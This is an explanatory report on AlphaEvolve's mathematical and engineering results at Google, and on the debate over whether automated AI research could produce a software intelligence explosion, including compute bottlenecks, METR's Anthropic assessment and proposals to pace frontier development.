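Davis wrote that AlphaEvolve's success on so many problems was impressive, since FunSearch had launched with only four. But an earlier paper had reached 592 spheres by studying geometric symmetries, and Davis thought that approach was more likely to lead to further progress. This is a reasonable worry about search mode in general, because it can find a way to fit a 593rd sphere without explaining why the sphere fits.

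Davis also complained that the developers had published only the 13 problems where AlphaEvolve set a record. Outsiders couldn't see where it had only matched the record or fallen short, or how much human time and computing each attempt had taken.

### The study with Terence Tao

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, covers 67 problems and reports failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The four mathematicians concede that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. The paper isn't a fully independent check, because Wagner also co-wrote the original AlphaEvolve paper and Gómez-Serrano and Tao had advised on it, but its tone is more careful than the original's.

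Georgiev and colleagues were impressed that one person could try AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems to see where it makes progress. Setting up a problem took a few hours on average, and they expect that a conventional approach starting from nothing would typically take much longer. However, the people doing the setup knew the problems well and included their advice in the prompts. Novikov and colleagues also report that, for some matrix sizes, adding their own ideas to the starting program improved the results. Neither paper shows how well AlphaEvolve works for someone who doesn't know the problem well.

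The study also measured costs on a problem about autocorrelation (how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself). An expensive model needed about half as many calls as a cheap one, but cost 15 times as much per unit of input and 30 times as much per unit of output. The cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheap ones, possibly because weaker models produce odder ideas.

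AlphaEvolve could beat a published record for a few dollars partly because it is capable and partly because the record was easy to beat. Some of these bounds had probably received little attention from anyone with a good optimiser and time to spare. The low cost makes AlphaEvolve more useful, but it also makes the number of broken records a poor measure of mathematical depth.

The four mathematicians found that AlphaEvolve did best on problems with a smooth scoring function, where a slightly better attempt got a slightly higher score, and sometimes struggled on problems without one. They also called the choice of evaluator critical to the quality of the results, for the same reason that Novikov and colleagues rounded their coefficients.

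The study's most interesting results came from "generalizer mode", in which AlphaEvolve had to write one program that worked for every size of a problem. The evaluator tested the program on a range of sizes. Writing such a program is harder than finding a single good object, but it can produce a pattern that a person can understand. One such construction, for a problem about Nikodym sets, inspired a separate paper by Tao.

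### From scores to proofs

Mathematicians need a proof to show that a pattern holds for all sizes, because a score covers only the sizes tested. In one case from the same study, AI systems supplied every step. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. Deep Think, a Gemini reasoning system, proved that the construction worked and derived a formula for its size. Another Google system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

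AlphaEvolve has since contributed to a theoretical result on matrix multiplication. Theorists study the exponent ω, the lowest power of n that the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply n×n matrices can approach. The methods with the lowest known exponents are impractical, but those exponents are far below the 2.792 that AlphaEvolve's 4×4 formula gives. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. An existing theorem turns any valid solution of a certain optimisation problem into a proven bound on ω, which makes the task well suited to AlphaEvolve. But about 60% of the gain came from a better optimiser that the researchers had built before they applied AlphaEvolve.

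This record lasted about two months. By late October OpenAI had published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement roughly 750 times as large. The proof started from identities for multiplying polynomials instead of the method researchers had been refining for 40 years. It didn't spell out an algorithm, but *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon did. Pass describes the result as "galactic", meaning that the hidden constants are far too large for any real computer. The comparison is unflattering to AlphaEvolve, which had tuned the best existing method very well, because the large gain came from replacing that method.

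Google DeepMind has also moved towards proofs for problems where the code can't be run. Today's computers can simulate only small quantum programs, so an evaluator can't test the larger ones that matter. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026), researchers built a library of quantum programming in Lean and wrote a formal specification for each problem. Teams of LLM agents then looked for programs that use fewer resources and proved each program's correctness and resource use in Lean. The agents shared results through wikis and discussed ideas at organised conferences.

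The largest gain was a factor of 290, for an arithmetic routine. The computing resources needed to simulate fusion, light-sensitive molecules and drug metabolism fell by factors of about 11, 8 and 2.5. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, the fusion program now needs 4,338 error-corrected qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), down from 5,650. These reductions apply to future machines, since no existing quantum computer could run the programs.

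Proving a program correct removes the risk that it passes its tests but fails in other cases. Someone still has to state the problem correctly, because Lean checks a program only against its specification. In this project, people wrote the specifications and chose the research directions.

By then, AI systems were also tackling central theoretical questions. In a 111-page preprint of 24 November 2026, OpenAI claimed a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4, though a computer had checked only part of the proof. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that if the proof holds, ω cannot be 2, the value researchers had long conjectured.

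## AlphaEvolve's savings inside Google and the debate over recursive self-improvement

AlphaEvolve's work on Google's own computers bears more directly on recursive self-improvement than the rest of its record. Schedulers, kernels and circuits suit AlphaEvolve because a timer, a simulator or a set of tests can score each change. Small savings also matter here because the same code runs all day on a vast number of machines.

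### The savings reported in 2025

Borg is the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no further job will fit. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that ranks the machines able to take a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. Novikov and colleagues give the new rule as

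score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, which raises the score of machines where the job would take similar shares of the free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free scores −2.5. One with 8 processors and only 10 GB free scores about −4.6, because the job would leave six processors free but only 2 GB of memory.

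The developers scored candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads, then tested the highest-scoring one on recent workloads not used in the search. After Google adopted the rule everywhere, measurements across its machines showed that it recovered 0.7% of computing resources on average.

The Gemini kernel multiplies large matrices during training. It cuts each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the size. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, scored candidates on half of them by running time on real TPUs (Google's AI chips), and kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The white paper says AlphaEvolve also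 reduced the engineering work from "several months" to days, but in the announcement two days earlier, Novikov and colleagues wrote "weeks" instead of "several months".

The largest percentage speedup was for FlashAttention, a routine for the step in which an LLM relates each piece of text to the others. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised and made the routine 32% faster ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement). The surrounding code became 15% faster. The developers compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final one was correct for all inputs. The result was for one configuration of a model that serves users on GPUs, the chips most other AI companies use, so it did not speed up Gemini's training.

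AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. The chip's designers checked the change, but the white paper gives no figure for the area or power saved. It reports that the standard design software, which runs later in the process, independently found the same improvement, so the edit probably made little difference to the finished chip. The edit did show that AlphaEvolve can work in the language chip designers use.

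### Additions in 2026 and what outsiders can check

In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said in the update that it had proposed a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the new chips, and called this "the latest example of TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In two days AlphaEvolve had also found better rules for deciding what a cache (a small, fast memory) should discard, a job that had previously taken people months. A change to Spanner, Google's global database, cut "write amplification", the amount of data the system physically writes for each unit it is asked to store, by 20%. AlphaEvolve's ideas for the compiler reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. The update gives much less detail about measurement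 than the white paper did.

Outsiders can't check any of these savings, because the workloads, Gemini's training code and the chip designs are private. Anyone can try the published scheduling rule on their own machines, but that wouldn't test the 0.7%, which depends on Google's mix of jobs. The press coverage didn't verify the savings either. VentureBeat, a technology news site, interviewed two of the developers, Matej Balog and Alexander Novikov, who repeated the company's figures. Balog said it was "quite unusual" for a scientific tool to have this much impact straight away.

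The closest thing to a checkable case involves encryption. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) deals with a method for computing with data while it stays encrypted. The team ran AlphaEvolve for up to 24 hours on 100 TPUs of a type that Google rents to the public. One central operation became 2.5 times faster, and two others 1.31 and 1.18 times. The paper cites code for the main changes, so an outside group could time them. However, most of the team works at Google, and the results table mistakenly lists a fall from 9.4 to 3.5 milliseconds as a 2.85-fold speedup, when it is 2.7-fold.

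Deleting a needless conversion between number formats gave the biggest single speedup in that study, nearly halving the running time. Engineers have worked far more on Google's own training code, which probably explains why AlphaEvolve found only a 1% improvement there. The May update also says that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

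### What a 1% saving adds up to

The two figures for the Gemini kernel show how much room was left. A kernel that runs 23% faster needs 1/1.23 of its old time, or about 81%, so it saves 19%. If that came to 1% of all training time, the kernel's share of training must have been

0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 5%

Cutting the kernel's running time to zero would therefore have saved only about 5%. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can't save more than that part's share of the whole. To save more, AlphaEvolve has to improve other kernels, which tend to have smaller shares.

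If AlphaEvolve kept cutting training time by 1% per round, training would take 0.99^n of the original time after n rounds, and half the original time after 69 rounds. At one round every three months, that would take about 17 years. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an OpenAI finding that image-recognition software doubled in efficiency about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017 through ordinary human research. To match that rate, AlphaEvolve would need to find a 1% saving roughly every week.

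This slightly understates what AlphaEvolve can do, because Google can run many searches at once. But faster kernels don't change a model's design or training data, and much of the progress in AI has come from changing those. The arithmetic fits Novikov and colleagues' own description of moderate gains over cycles of months. They hope for larger gains if people write good evaluators for many more problems.

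### A model of research that speeds itself up

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, ask whether progress would accelerate even without more hardware if AI took over all of the research, including the choice of what to try. They call this a "software intelligence explosion". Better software means more and better AI researchers on the same chips, but each further improvement is harder to find because people and machines have already made the easy ones.

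The returns to software research, r, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For efficiency to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.4, if r is 2, and by a factor of 4 if r is 0.5.

In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

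2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next four go as follows.

| r | Months for each doubling | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | under 3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. At r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years, so some physical limit would intervene first.

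To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For example, if efficiency doubles every 15 months and cumulative effort doubles every 20, r is 20/15, or about 1.3. They find that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, so r is probably above 1. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson guesses there is a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

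The estimate may credit researchers with some progress that came from added computing power, because the number of researchers and the computing power for their experiments grew at the same time. The model also doesn't describe AlphaEvolve as it was in 2025, when people chose every problem and wrote every evaluator.

### Whether scarce compute would stop it

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and on fixed hardware a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips as a thousand. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a formula for how far one input can replace another. With equal weights on compute K and research labour L, both set to 1 at the start, the rate of research is

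Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and unlimited labour can't make up for fixed compute. As L grows indefinitely, Y approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ), which is sensitive to small changes in ρ. Research can go at most 2 times as fast if ρ = −1, 4 times if ρ = −0.5, and 32 times if ρ = −0.2.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, raised this objection. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes them as saying that there is "no good estimate of this key parameter" and that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often complements.

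In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how readily labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour can readily replace compute. In their other model, which allows for the possibility that the experiments that matter may have to grow with the largest models, the two are strong complements. The dataset is small, and it can't settle the assumption about experiments that makes the two results differ.

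Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* identifies the same crux. AI researchers can try thousands of ideas with little compute if an improvement found in a small model also works in a large one, but not if the most important improvements show up only at large scale.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling the labour speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, instead of 2. In the earlier formula, each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.8. If software gains reduce the compute needed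 per experiment at the same rate, the threshold returns to 1.

AlphaEvolve is a small example of Eth and Davidson's reply, because a faster kernel reduces the computing time needed for every experiment that uses it. It also illustrates the objection. AlphaEvolve can try a great many versions of a kernel because timing each one takes little computing time, but scoring a new LLM design requires training a model, which takes far more.

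### Evidence and forecasts from late 2026

By late 2026 there was direct evidence from inside Anthropic, though not Google, on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this figure much more easily than Google's.

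METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Tadepalli objects that the computing power used for experiments also matters, and that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more of it when they speed up. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share below half. A company can double its pace this way while it keeps buying chips, so METR's finding doesn't show that r is above 1 on fixed hardware.

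It may still have crossed a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy, which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already passed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had passed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

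Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, changed position over the three months to mid-November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument rests mainly on mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without showing much ability to pose deep new questions. Patel thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research, because companies want training methods that measurably work and don't need a theory of why. If so, AI research closely resembles the problems AlphaEvolve handles well. But the comparison with mathematics is weaker when it comes to testing ideas, because training a model to see whether an idea works at scale takes far more computing than checking a proof.

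Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance of a long software-only feedback loop in the next three years at 10–20%, and gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. They disagree mainly about how long the loop would last, and therefore about r and compute.

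Epoch AI's tests support some of Erdil's caution. The institute gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the institute's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for systems like the co-scientist that rely on an LLM to choose between ideas.

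These tasks come from a research institute rather than a laboratory that trains frontier models, where more of the work is measured by a score. The best model's average had also reached 82% by November. Still, people chose what AlphaEvolve worked on and recognised which results were good, and current models do worst at these parts of research in Epoch's tests.

### Proposals to slow automated research

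In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

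Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Such a wait would hardly affect a loop like AlphaEvolve's, which already takes months to produce a gain of about 1%. In the r = 2 case above, if each doubling counted as a new model, a 90-day wait would start to slow progress at about the fifth doubling, when the time per doubling falls to three months.

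Others would restrict the inputs to research. Tadepalli's analysis supports limiting compute for experiments, since that compute explains so much of the acceleration. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he says, China could steal the results partway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.
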